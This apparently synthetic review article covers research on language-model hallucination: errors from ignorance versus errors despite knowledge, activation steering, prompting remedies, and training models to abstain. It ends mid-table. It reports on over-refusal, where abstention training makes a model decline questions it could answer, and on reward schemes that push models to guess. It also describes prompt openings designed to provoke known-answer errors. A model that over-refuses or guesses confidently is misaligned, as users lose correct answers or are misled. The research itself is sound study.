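# Matching remedies to hallucination type in language models

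## Two kinds of factual error and what a remedy can change

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Training on a very large body of text stores many facts in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. These facts are the model's parametric knowledge, as opposed to facts that a user or a search engine places in its input. Parametric knowledge lets a model answer closed-book questions, which are factual questions asked without documents or search. The model also gets many of these wrong, usually in the same even tone as when it is right. A factually wrong answer given as if it were true is a hallucination.

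Two examples show how differently a wrong answer can come about. In an invented one, someone asks a model for the birthplace of a provincial land surveyor who died in 1870. The town's name appears nowhere in the model's training text, but the model names a town anyway. In a real one, from *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, for the national animal of Greenland. The model correctly answered "polar bear" when the prompt began with a few solved quiz questions, but "Arctic fox" when it began with a different opening. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) prints that second opening in full. It contains nothing false and nothing about animals, only an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate, followed by one solved question about who wrote *To Kill a Mockingbird*.

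An error from ignorance, such as the surveyor's birthplace, is a wrong answer to a question whose answer the model does not hold. In an error despite knowledge, such as the Arctic fox, the model holds the right answer but gives a wrong one. Some papers label these errors HK− and HK+, respectively. Errors despite knowledge are not rare. Simhi and colleagues tested three small models on questions they otherwise answered reliably, and found that mild instructions to be truthful led to wrong answers on 4 to 5 percent of those from the TriviaQA dataset and 8 to 12 percent of those from the Natural Questions dataset.

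Research on hallucination often doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 hallucination papers from five major conferences. About 15 percent of the papers concluded that the model needed outside knowledge, most without checking whether rephrasing the question would eliminate the error.

### Testing whether a model holds a fact

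Nobody can yet read a list of facts off a model's weights, so the tests in use mostly go by what the model writes.

The test that takes less computation is to ask the model the same question several times. Simhi, Herzig and their co-authors put three solved questions ahead of each test question and collected six answers. They got one by taking the most probable word at every step and the other five by sampling at a temperature of 0.5, which sometimes selects a less probable word. They classed a fact as known if all six answers were right and unknown if none were, and set aside the questions in between. *HACK* reports that Llama-3.1-8B got all six answers right on 66 percent of TriviaQA questions, none right on 31 percent, and some right on 3 percent. On Natural Questions the figures were 31, 64 and 5 percent. The labels are fairly stable when the researchers vary the temperature or the number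 of answers, but less so when they remove the solved examples.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, start instead from the kind of text in which the model probably encountered the fact in training. They cut off a Wikipedia passage just before the name or date that completes a statement and have the model continue it. Because a chat model may continue in some other reasonable direction, they also try a version that replaces the passage's last sentence with a direct question. The model writes eight answers to each version without thinking (generating intermediate text first), because thinking might let it work the answer out. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers to either version are right.

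Knowing a fact, on their definition, takes more. The model must get more than half of its answers right on every one of four questions, with two phrasings in each of two directions: where did Oasis play their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club? An encoded fact that the model cannot produce reliably when asked is a recall failure. (The same test underlies a benchmark of 2,150 Wikipedia facts.)

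These two tests can give opposite results for the same fact, because repeated sampling checks whether the model succeeds with one ordinary prompt, while the original-context test uses an unusually helpful one. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) offers a formal way to describe the difference. Let P(a | q) be the probability that the model gives the right answer a when the question is worded as q, and let ε be a fixed threshold above one half.

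- If P(a | q) > ε for every wording, the knowledge is prompt-agnostic.
- If P(a | q) < ε for every wording, the question is unanswerable for that model.
- Anything else is prompt-sensitive knowledge.

Nobody can try every wording, so a verdict of "unanswerable" always rests on a search that stopped somewhere.

Kim and colleagues test a model with up to thirty paraphrases of each question, under several instructions and sampling settings. An extra paraphrase can move a question out of the "no knowledge" category but never into it, so, as they note, the size of that category is an upper bound on how many answers the model lacks. The labels stabilize after about ten paraphrases, so adding more would probably change little. However, none of the paraphrases gave the model a surrounding passage that might have helped it answer.

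The two tests may classify the same error differently. In an example from Simhi, Herzig and their co-authors, Llama-3.1-8B answered that there are twelve pipers in "The Twelve Days of Christmas". The right answer is eleven, and the six-answer test classified the error as ignorance. But the line about eleven pipers piping must appear in many copies of the lyrics. Given the song up to that point, the model might well complete it correctly, and the original-context test would then count the fact as encoded and the error as a recall failure. The opposite disagreement seems to be rare. Calderon and colleagues found that models failed the original-context test but still knew the fact without thinking in fewer than 0.5 percent of cases, which they attributed to noise or grading mistakes.

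Sampling more answers does not fully solve the problem. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to score candidate answers as right or wrong. For 9 percent of the questions, the model never produced the true answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe scored it above every wrong candidate when the researchers added it by hand. Recognising a supplied answer is easier than producing it, so these results are good evidence that the model stores the association but weaker evidence that any remedy could make it produce the answer.

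Knowledge also comes in degrees. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, collected 170 answers per question from a Google model, PaLM 2-S, using ten different sets of solved examples, and sorted the questions into four grades:

| Grade | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known: the most probable answer is always right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
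| Maybe known: the most probable answer is right with some sets of examples | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known: the right answer appears only in random samples | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown: the right answer never appears | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

Here 40 percent of the questions fall between the extremes, against 3 to 5 percent for Llama-3.1-8B in the six-answer test. The models and question sets differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But much of the gap probably comes from the tests, because six answers to one fixed prompt tend to agree more than answers to ten different prompts. The number of prompts also affects the "unknown" grade. When Gekhman and colleagues used fewer than ten, the model later got more of the supposedly unknown questions right. Error from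 ignorance and error despite knowledge are therefore best seen as two ends of a scale, and a study that keeps only the ends includes only the clearest cases.

### The argument for matching

A remedy can supply information the model lacks, make stored information easier to reach, or turn a wrong answer into an abstention, such as "I don't know".

In the surveyor example, if neither the weights nor the input contains any information about his birthplace, nothing the model computes from them can single out the right town. Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it runs, is perhaps the plainest case. The vector is the same for every question, so it cannot contain the name of one particular town. Simhi and colleagues similarly argue in *HACK* that because steering draws on no external data, any correct answer it brings out must depend on knowledge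 already in the model.

A model can get around this in two ways. It can guess, and if a question has only a handful of plausible answers, any remedy that makes the model choose again will produce some correct answers by chance. It can also infer. A model that has encoded the fact that the surveyor's father ran a mill in a certain village could reasonably answer with that village. Calderon et al. use the term "inference without encoding" for cases where a fact fails the encoding test but the model gets it right only by thinking, and they warn that relying on such inference may encourage hallucination.

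In the Greenland example, by contrast, the polar bear is in the model's weights and a small change of prompt is enough to bring it out, so a remedy that changes only the prompt or the computation can work. Supplying a document about Greenland would also help, though it may be unnecessary. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that retrieved text can introduce noise when the model already has what it needs. Abstention would prevent the Arctic fox answer, but it would also lose the correct answer the model could have given. The argument therefore almost completely rules out treating a missing fact with a remedy that adds no information, but it advises against other pairings mainly because they can involve unnecessary effort or lose correct answers.

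The finding that changing the prompt does not cure ignorance may be circular if "ignorance" means that no prompt produces the right answer. Kim and colleagues reply that the remedies they tested were given only the original question, never the paraphrases used to assign the labels, and that the difference between the error types also appeared for remedies that do no rephrasing. This reply is fair, but it does not cover every study. *HACK* uses steering to check its labels, on the assumption that steering can work only where knowledge exists. The results can support the labels if one accepts that assumption, but they cannot also serve as independent proof of it.

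Some facts are also mislabelled as "no knowledge" when the model does encode them, so a remedy that adds no information should appear to fix a few errors caused by ignorance. A small success rate on these errors therefore does not refute the argument, but a large one would, unless the labels turned out to be very inaccurate.

### What each remedy can supply

The survey already sorts remedies by the state of the model's knowledge. For facts that a model knows but produces only under some prompts, it lists better prompts, reasoning before the answer, self-refinement, and changes to decoding (including steering). For facts the model lacks, it lists retrieval, weight editing and fine-tuning. It reserves refusal for questions that nobody can answer, but notes that existing refusal methods do not separate these from questions that are only outside one model's knowledge. On refusal, the table below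 departs from the survey and follows Simhi, Herzig and their co-authors, who argue that a model without the needed knowledge should consult an outside source or abstain.

| Remedy | What it can supply | Error from ignorance | Error despite knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: finding documents and placing them in the input | The fact, in the input | Repairs it if the documents contain the fact | Can repair it, perhaps needlessly |
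| Knowledge injection: training new facts into the weights | The fact, in the weights | Repairs it if the model learns the fact | Adds little that is new |
| Abstention training: teaching the model to decline | No fact, only a way out of answering | Replaces it with "I don't know" | Replaces it too, and forgoes a stored answer |
| Activation steering | No fact, only a shift in activations | No repair beyond lucky guesses | Can repair it |
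| Factuality decoding: changing how the next word follows from the model's own scores | No fact, only a different choice of words | No repair beyond lucky guesses | Can repair it |
| Self-verification: having the model check, or choose among, its own answers | No fact, only a second judgement | No repair beyond guesses and inference | Can repair it if the right answer comes up |
| Thinking | No outside fact, only more computation and related facts from memory | No repair beyond guesses and inference | Can repair it |

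These entries are predictions. They follow from what each remedy has to work with, and experiments on the remedies can prove them wrong.

Self-verification adds no information when the model generates the candidate answers, but a test that supplies them, such as a multiple-choice question, adds information by including the correct one. Kim and colleagues raise this doubt about one of the methods they examined. Thinking is the hardest remedy to classify. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) attribute its benefit on simple factual questions partly to the extra computation and partly to related facts that the model writes down before answering. These facts come from the model's own weights, and some are false, which makes a wrong final answer more likely.

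A first broad test partly supports the table. Kim and colleagues ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Where no rephrasing had produced the right answer, methods that draw on external knowledge corrected about 20 percent of the errors they detected. Methods that intervene while the model writes, or check the answer afterwards, corrected almost none. But the external-knowledge methods, of which there were only three, did better on errors that rephrasing could fix than on those that seemed to need outside facts. The researchers' explanation is that adding knowledge helps only if it is the knowledge that was missing, which is why the first row of the table includes an "if".

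For facts in the middle of the scale, the last two columns are not clearly separate. "Journalist" appears among PaLM 2-S's answers about Scott McGrew, but never as the most probable one. A method that samples many answers and picks among them could find it, while one that checks only the most probable answer would have to reject that answer and get the model to produce another.

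## Steering and prompting tried on both kinds of error

The most direct check on these predictions is to apply one remedy to both kinds of error and compare how often it works. Adi Simhi of the Technion in Israel led two such experiments, one in 2024 that added an instruction to the prompt and one in 2025, reported in *HACK*, that steered the model's activations. Both used questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions and the same three small models, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. These are base models, meaning they had not been trained to follow instructions.

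### An instruction to be factual

Errors from ignorance are easy to collect, because the model fails on those questions anyway. Errors despite knowledge take some provoking. Simhi and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and asked them again after one of four openings:

- an instruction to be truthful, like the one that led to "Arctic fox";
- a request for help in the voice of some character, such as a jittery grandmother;
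- a story, complete with spelling mistakes, about a student called Bob who needs only half marks to pass a test;
- three solved questions with false answers, such as Berlin for the capital of France.

The false examples made the models get 11 to 24 percent of known questions wrong, compared with 4 to 14 percent for the other openings.

The prompting remedy added one sentence at the very start of the prompt. The sentence began "Generate answers that are entirely factual and precise" and asked for this regardless of any issues in the text. The researchers tested it on 500 randomly chosen errors of each kind for every combination of model, dataset and opening, then repeated the test with a paraphrase. The ranges below cover the three models and two datasets.

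| Opening | Errors despite knowledge corrected | Same, with the reworded sentence | Errors from ignorance corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness instruction | 17–34% | 15–25% | 1.6–2.4% |
| Character | 21–35% | 17–26% | 1.6–3.2% |
| Story about Bob | 17–28% | 15–20% | 0.8–2.4% |
| False examples | 9–51% | 8–18% | 1.2–2.8% |

With the original sentence, the worst result for errors despite knowledge is 45 corrections out of 500, and the best for errors from ignorance is 16. With the reworded sentence, the figures are 39 and 17. This gap should appear if the argument for matching is correct. Simhi and colleagues attribute the few corrections among errors from ignorance to mislabelled questions.

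It is less clear that the sentence worked because it asked for facts. To write the truthfulness instructions that provoked errors, the researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase "Generate answers that are entirely factual and precise". The remedy begins with the same words. So in the first row of the table, the model had already been asked to be factual and had answered wrongly. A near-copy of that request then corrected 17 to 34 percent of these errors. If the meaning of the request mattered, the first request should have prevented these errors.

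The rewording results also support this. On TriviaQA, with the false examples, the original sentence corrected 49.2 percent of the errors Mistral made despite knowing the answer, while the reworded one corrected 18.2 percent. Much of the effect probably comes from simply changing the prompt. A neutral sentence of similar length would have tested this, but the experiment did not include one.

### Inference-Time Intervention

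Steering changes a model's internal activations and leaves the prompt unchanged. The version in *HACK* is based on *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), which mainly used LLaMA-7B, an early open model. That work started from a finding on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes of the model's activations distinguished true answers from false ones with accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than the model's own accuracy in answering the questions.

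Models of this kind process text in layers, each with several attention heads. A head gathers information from earlier words and adds it to the running calculation as a vector, or list of numbers. Li and colleagues trained one probe for each head. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best classified 83.3 percent of answers correctly. The researchers kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and, for each, found the direction from its average activation for false answers to its average for true ones. At every step as the model wrote, they shifted each head's activation along its direction by ασ, where σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction and α is a strength the user chooses. Because the shift is constant, a developer can build it permanently into the model's weights.

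The benchmark's main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model cannot do well by always replying "I have no comment". Steering raised this score from 32.5 to 65.1 percent for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. LLaMA-7B itself gained less, rising from 30.5 to 43.5 percent with 5 percent of the questions available for finding the steering directions. Using those questions as solved examples in the prompt did better, at 49.5 percent. Stronger steering also made the models reply "I have no comment" more often. Other researchers have since used steering to produce refusals on purpose.

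Li and colleagues aimed at errors in which the correct answer is in some sense stored in the model, but they did not sort the questions by whether it was. When they tried the TruthfulQA directions on ordinary factual questions, accuracy rose from 89.6 to 91.1 percent on TriviaQA and from 46.6 to 51.3 percent on Natural Questions. The model only had to rank the true answer above a plausible false one written by GPT-4, so the gains show better recognition of a supplied answer but not that steering helps a model produce one.

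### Steering both kinds of error

Simhi and colleagues did sort the questions, and they required the model to write the answer itself. Their procedure had five steps.

1. They collected up to 1,000 correct answers, 1,000 errors despite knowledge and 1,000 errors from ignorance for each model and type of opening. They used 70 percent of these for computing the vectors, 10 percent for choosing settings and 20 percent for testing.
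2. They recorded the model's activations at the last token (word or piece of a word) of each answer.
3. They averaged the activations over the correct answers to get F, and over the wrong answers to get H.
4. They picked the 48 attention heads whose activations best separated right answers from wrong ones.
5. On each test question, they replaced the activation E of each chosen head with E′ = E + α(F − H), setting α to 5, and let the model carry on from there.

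The difference F − H points from a typical wrong answer towards a typical right one. The researchers computed it separately for the two kinds of error. H was the average over errors from ignorance when they steered those errors, and the average over errors despite knowledge when they steered those.

On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13 to 21 percent of errors despite knowledge and 5 to 7 percent of errors from ignorance. On Natural Questions, the ranges were 7 to 23 percent and 2 to 7 percent. Steering corrected a larger share of errors despite knowledge in all 24 combinations of model, dataset and opening, but the difference was sometimes small. With the story about Bob, for example, it corrected 7.3 percent of Gemma's errors despite knowledge on Natural Questions and 4.9 percent of its errors from ignorance.

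The tests were fairly small. Llama made about 825 errors despite knowledge on TriviaQA under the "realistic" openings, which imitate ordinary requests to a chatbot. A test set of one fifth of these has 165 questions, so Llama's 15.76 percent correction rate amounts to about 26 corrected answers per test. The results do not show whether steering works equally well on high-certainty errors, which *HACK* examines separately.

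### Corrected answers per hundred questions

Errors from ignorance are much more common than errors despite knowledge, so a higher correction rate need not mean more corrected answers. Llama's results on TriviaQA under the realistic openings show how this works out. Of every 100 questions, the model knows 66.0. It gets 5.21 percent of these wrong, and steering corrects 15.76 percent of those errors:

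66.0 × 0.0521 × 0.1576 ≈ 0.5 answers

Another 30.6 questions are unknown to the model, and steering corrects 4.85 percent of them:

30.6 × 0.0485 ≈ 1.5 answers

Errors from ignorance therefore supply almost three times as many corrected answers, at less than a third of the correction rate. (The experiment left out the 3.4 questions in between.)

This result depends on how often the model gets known questions wrong. With the same correction rates, the two kinds of error would contribute equally if that share rose from 5 percent to about 14 percent. Provocative prompts can push it higher, as when Mistral got 18 percent of known TriviaQA questions wrong after the false examples. By the same arithmetic, the 2024 instruction corrected about 5.8 errors on known questions per 100 questions, against 0.9 errors from ignorance. Under ordinary prompts, though, most of the errors that steering corrects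 are labelled as ignorance.

This seems to conflict with the idea that steering can only bring out what a model already holds. Mislabelling could explain the result if the model holds the answers to some questions labelled "unknown", and the two experiments allow a rough check. Suppose that a remedy which adds no information never corrects a truly missing fact, and that it works equally well on every error where the model holds the answer. Then the correction rate on "unknown" questions divided by the rate on known ones gives the share of "unknown" questions that are mislabelled. For Llama on TriviaQA with the truthfulness openings, the steering results give 4.73 ÷ 16.77, or 28 percent. The instruction results give 1.6 ÷ 19.4, or 8 percent.

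Both experiments took these questions from the same pool of 7,356 that Llama had failed six times, so the two estimates should agree. They don't, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. Some of the corrections may be lucky guesses, which steering could encourage by making the model's usual wrong answer less likely. Or steering may be especially good at recovering facts that the six-answer test missed. *HACK* does not list the corrected questions, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

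Steering can also spoil correct answers. Simhi and colleagues measured this by applying each vector to questions the model had answered correctly. Llama still answered 96.97 percent of these TriviaQA questions correctly with the vector for errors despite knowledge, and 97.58 percent with the vector for errors from ignorance. Even these small percentage losses can mean many new errors, because the model answers many questions correctly without steering.

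| Llama-3.1-8B, realistic openings, per 100 questions | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors despite knowledge | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Corrections among them | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Errors from ignorance | 30.6 | 64.4 |
| Corrections among them | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Correct answers lost with the vector for errors despite knowledge | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Correct answers lost with the vector for errors from ignorance | 1.5 | 0.6 |

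Steering every question with the vector for errors despite knowledge would lose more correct answers than it gained on its own kind of error, on both TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The vector for errors from ignorance would roughly break even on TriviaQA and gain about three answers per 100 on Natural Questions. These estimates leave out each vector's effect on the other kind of error, which *HACK* does not report. The losses also varied by one or two percentage points between random splits of the data, enough to turn the TriviaQA result for the ignorance vector into a net gain or a net loss.

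Stronger steering corrects more errors but also spoils more correct answers. While choosing their settings, Simhi and colleagues also tried steering the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each word's vector separately. On Natural Questions, this corrected 32 percent of Llama's errors despite knowledge, compared with 13 percent for steering the attention heads. But it also spoiled 15 percent of correct answers, compared with 2 percent. Per 100 questions, steering the MLPs would gain about 1.2 correct answers and lose about 4.2, which is why they chose to steer the attention heads instead.

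The losses would matter less if steering applied only to wrong answers. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) criticises Inference-Time Intervention for applying the same strength to everything the model writes, and proposes a method that adjusts the strength for each answer and tries to leave correct ones alone. Such a method must detect errors reliably. Choosing between remedies would also require telling the two kinds of error apart, which the 2024 classifiers could do only moderately well.

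### Whether any disturbance would do

Both experiments may have a more basic problem. They count a question as known if the model answers it correctly after one particular prompt, and as an error despite knowledge if a different prompt makes the model get it wrong. Almost by construction, this selects answers that small changes can alter. Any further change might correct some of them, even one unrelated to truth.

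Figures in *HACK* allow an estimate of how many errors a change of opening alone corrects. For each model, Simhi and colleagues compared the known questions it got wrong under one type of opening with those it got wrong under another. Of all the questions in at least one of the two sets, 29 to 47 percent were in both. If the sets are about the same size, 36 to 55 percent of the questions a model gets wrong under one opening come out right under the other. Swapping openings therefore corrects more errors than steering did, even though nobody designed these openings to help. The comparison is a little unfair to steering, which had to work with the troublesome opening still in place, but it still shows how unstable these errors are.

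*HACK* does not report the obvious control, which is to steer in a random direction. Li and colleagues did run one on TruthfulQA, where LLaMA-7B scored 30.5 percent without steering, 31.2 percent with random directions and 42.3 percent with the directions from false to true answers. This comparison is not conclusive, because random steering also changed the model's next-word predictions much less (a KL divergence of 0.02, against 0.27 for the truth directions). A fairer test would use random steering strong enough to change the predictions just as much, with results reported separately for known and unknown questions.

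Disturbing a model's internal activity is not enough by itself to correct its errors. When Simhi and colleagues pushed the residual stream, the main channel that carries information from layer to layer, Llama corrected no errors of either kind and lost every correct answer. This rules out very strong pushes as a remedy, but is little evidence about moderate ones. Steering corrected 16 percent of the errors Llama made despite knowing the answer and spoiled only 3 percent of its correct answers, but an arbitrary push could do the same if most correct answers are stable and most of these errors are easily changed.

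Each kind of error had its own vector, so the gap in correction rates might also partly reflect the quality of the vectors. For errors from ignorance, F comes from questions the model knows and H from questions it doesn't, so F − H may capture how familiar a subject is as well as whether the answer is right. Applying each vector to both kinds of error would have separated these effects. The 2024 experiment avoided this problem by using the same sentence for both kinds of error, and the gap there was usually wider, so the vectors probably don't explain the whole difference.

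The two kinds of error are still distinct. Steering or a stray sentence in the prompt can restore "polar bear" only if the model is able to produce that answer, and six failures in a row are some evidence that it can't. But part of the gap in correction rates follows from how the researchers chose the questions. The experiments support the claim that many errors despite knowledge can be corrected without outside information. They give much weaker support to the idea that steering corrects these errors by moving the model towards truth.

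### Later tests of steering

Results on newer models have been less encouraging than the original ones. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026) reimplemented Inference-Time Intervention for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on 100 TruthfulQA questions at four strengths. At the best strength, 56 percent of answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 58 percent without steering. Sampling at a low temperature scored 2 points higher than no steering.

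With 100 questions, a difference of 2 points in either direction could easily be chance. Sun also tested α only up to 5, whereas Li and colleagues used 15 or 20, though the scales may not match between implementations. Still, the result makes a gain like Alpaca's look unlikely for this model, perhaps because it has less room to improve. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already scores about 61 percent on the full benchmark without help, and Sun suggests that instruction training may have already produced much of the gain such methods can offer.

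In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how steering affects individual answers. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about 1,000 factual questions from the SimpleQA Verified benchmark. For each question, they compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They then steered the model along directions that separate true from false statements. Some directions were specific to one area, such as empirical facts or fiction, and one was common to all areas.

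The specific directions raised the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities by 0.05 on average, which makes the ratio about 5 percent larger. The general direction lowered the logarithm by 0.07. Steering had the largest effect where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer (about 0.10 for the specific directions) and hardly any where it favoured the wrong one. Ying and colleagues conclude that steering reinforces correct knowledge the model already has instead of turning wrong answers into right ones.

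In *HACK*, by contrast, steering corrected up to about a fifth of the errors made despite knowledge. The difference may come from the vectors. Simhi and colleagues built theirs from the same model's own mistakes, on the same dataset and after the same type of opening, whereas the directions in the later study came from unrelated true and false statements. The errors also differed. *HACK* used questions that the model had answered correctly under another prompt, while SimpleQA Verified is hard for a model of Llama's size, and Llama may not have known the answers to many of the questions on which it favoured the wrong one. If so, the argument for matching predicts that steering would have no effect there, but Ying and colleagues did not test which answers the model knew.

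## Training a model to decline questions it cannot answer

If a model never learned the land surveyor's birthplace, steering it towards the truth will not produce the answer. Without outside help, the best a model can do with such a question is decline it. Since 2023, researchers have tried several ways of training models to do this.

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early method that later work often uses for comparison. The paper attributes hallucination partly to fine-tuning, in which developers further train a model on example questions and answers. Every example includes an answer, even if the model never learned the fact, so the model learns to answer regardless.

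In R-Tuning, Zhang and colleagues first have the model answer each training question once. They add "I am sure" after the correct answer if the model's answer matches it and "I am unsure" if it doesn't, then fine-tune the model on these examples. The fine-tuned model always answers and then reports whether it is sure, so strictly speaking it doesn't decline questions. They also tried replacing the answer with an expression of uncertainty. Later researchers who compare their methods with R-Tuning usually mean something like this second version, with "I don't know" as the training answer to unknown questions.

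A variant called R-Tuning-U asks each question ten times and sorts the questions by how much the answers vary. It measures this by the entropy

u = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of the ten answers that give answer j. Ten identical answers give u = 0, and ten different ones give u ≈ 2.3. The half of the questions with the highest u count as uncertain. This sorting needs no correct answers, but it has an obvious weakness: a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times also scores 0, so the question counts as certain.

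Early results were mixed. Zhang and colleagues scored models on how well their confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, using factual fill-in-the-blank questions from subject areas left out of training. LLaMA-13B scored 77.3 out of 100 after R-Tuning and 64.1 after ordinary fine-tuning, but the smaller LLaMA-7B scored lower after R-Tuning (74.6) than after ordinary fine-tuning (78.1).

### Why models guess

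In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation concerns pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that if a model's probabilities match its training text well, its error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in that text. This share estimates the chance that the next fact will be one the text never mentioned, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong. A model that always replied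 "I don't know" would not be subject to this bound. The bound therefore helps explain where errors from ignorance come from, but not why so many remain after later training.

To explain why models guess instead of declining, Kalai and colleagues point to the way developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns none, so a developer who trains or selects models for high scores will tend to get models that guess. Of ten widely used benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

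They propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be before answering. If that threshold is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, and the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero exactly when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90 percent likely to be right. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites Kalai and colleagues for its own simpler scheme, in which a reply can earn up to three points for three correct facts and declining earns one.

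The incentive argument is mostly arithmetic, and Kalai and colleagues did not train any models to test it. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that comes close to a test. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". Averaged over four sets of questions, the model declined to answer about 15 percent of questions before this training and none afterwards. Right answers rose from 32 to 37 percent, but wrong ones rose from 53 to 63 percent. So this kind of scoring can remove abstention, at least in a small model. It is harder to tell how much of the guessing in commercial models has the same cause, because their developers rarely publish the rewards they train with.

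Users can't rely on a model's wording to spot its guesses either. *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) reports that 75 percent of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64 percent of the time, but unhedged answers were still wrong 40 percent of the time.

### Steering towards "I don't know"

Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) at Meta developed CASAL (Contrastive Activation Steering for Amortized Learning), which uses activation steering to train a model to decline questions it cannot answer. "Amortized" means that the developer applies the steering once, during training, instead of every time the model runs. The procedure has five steps.

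1. The model answers each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. If at least seven answers are right, the question counts as known. If at least seven are wrong, it counts as unknown. The researchers drop the rest.
2. They record the model's activations in the residual stream at one chosen layer, at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. They average these over the known questions to get K, and over the unknown ones to get U.
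3. They compute a target for each question from its own activation a. The target is a + α(U − K) for an unknown question and a + α(K − U) for a known one, where α sets the strength.
4. They train part of that single layer to produce the targets, by minimising the squared distance between its output and the target.
5. They put the trained weights back into the model, which then runs as usual.

Yang and colleagues chose the layer by first steering at different layers to find where it best reduced answers to unknown questions without harming answers to known ones. None of the training text contains the words "I don't know". Those words aren't needed because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models they used, already declined about half of the unknown questions from TriviaQA, and CASAL makes it decline more often.

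This is consistent with the claim that steering can't treat ignorance, which was about supplying the missing answer. That answer is different for every question, whereas "I don't know" suits them all, so one vector may be enough to make a model decline. In *HACK*, steering errors from ignorance towards correct answers rarely worked. CASAL uses much the same technique but pushes unknown questions roughly the opposite way. A model needs the fact to answer correctly (except by luck or inference) but not to decline, so the behaviour a method aims at matters more here than how the method works internally.

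Yang and colleagues report that CASAL reduces hallucination by about 30 to 40 percent overall, though results on individual datasets vary more widely. After training on TriviaQA questions based on Wikipedia, the model answered 32 percent of the unknown TriviaQA questions based on web pages, down from 51 percent. On PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and works, the figure fell from 74 to 23 percent. They also report a drop from 51 to 12 percent on a third dataset, EntityQA, after training only on TriviaQA. But the starting hallucination rate and accuracy for EntityQA in that comparison match those for the TriviaQA web questions to two decimal places (the refusal rates differ), so there may be a copying mistake. With 640 training examples, CASAL matched or beat other kinds of fine-tuning that used 12,800.

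Steering the model while it runs reduced answers to unknown questions about as well as CASAL did, but did more damage elsewhere. When Yang and colleagues steered the late layers, accuracy on known questions fell from about 90 percent to about 10. This is probably because a fixed vector pushes the model towards refusing every question, whereas CASAL's trained layer can respond differently to known and unknown questions.

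In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) found a similar side effect in Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. They computed their vector from pairs of questions, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel. Adding the vector in some of the middle layers made the model decline more questions about invented things, but also more about real ones. Random vectors, a control missing from *HACK*, had no such effect. Invented titles are an easy case, however, because a model that can detect an unfamiliar name might still fail to detect that it lacks a particular fact about a familiar person.

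### The cost on known questions

Training a model to abstain can lead to over-refusal, in which the model declines questions it would have answered correctly. On known questions, Yang and colleagues compared CASAL with three common training methods: ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, preference training (DPO) on pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning (GRPO), which rewards the model's own replies.

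| Known questions only | PopQA accuracy | PopQA refusals | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 91.1% | 18.2% | 95.8% | 7.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.9% | 20.3% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| Preference training | 90.3% | 21.8% | 95.3% | 14.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.8% | 17.5% | 91.7% | 17.8% |
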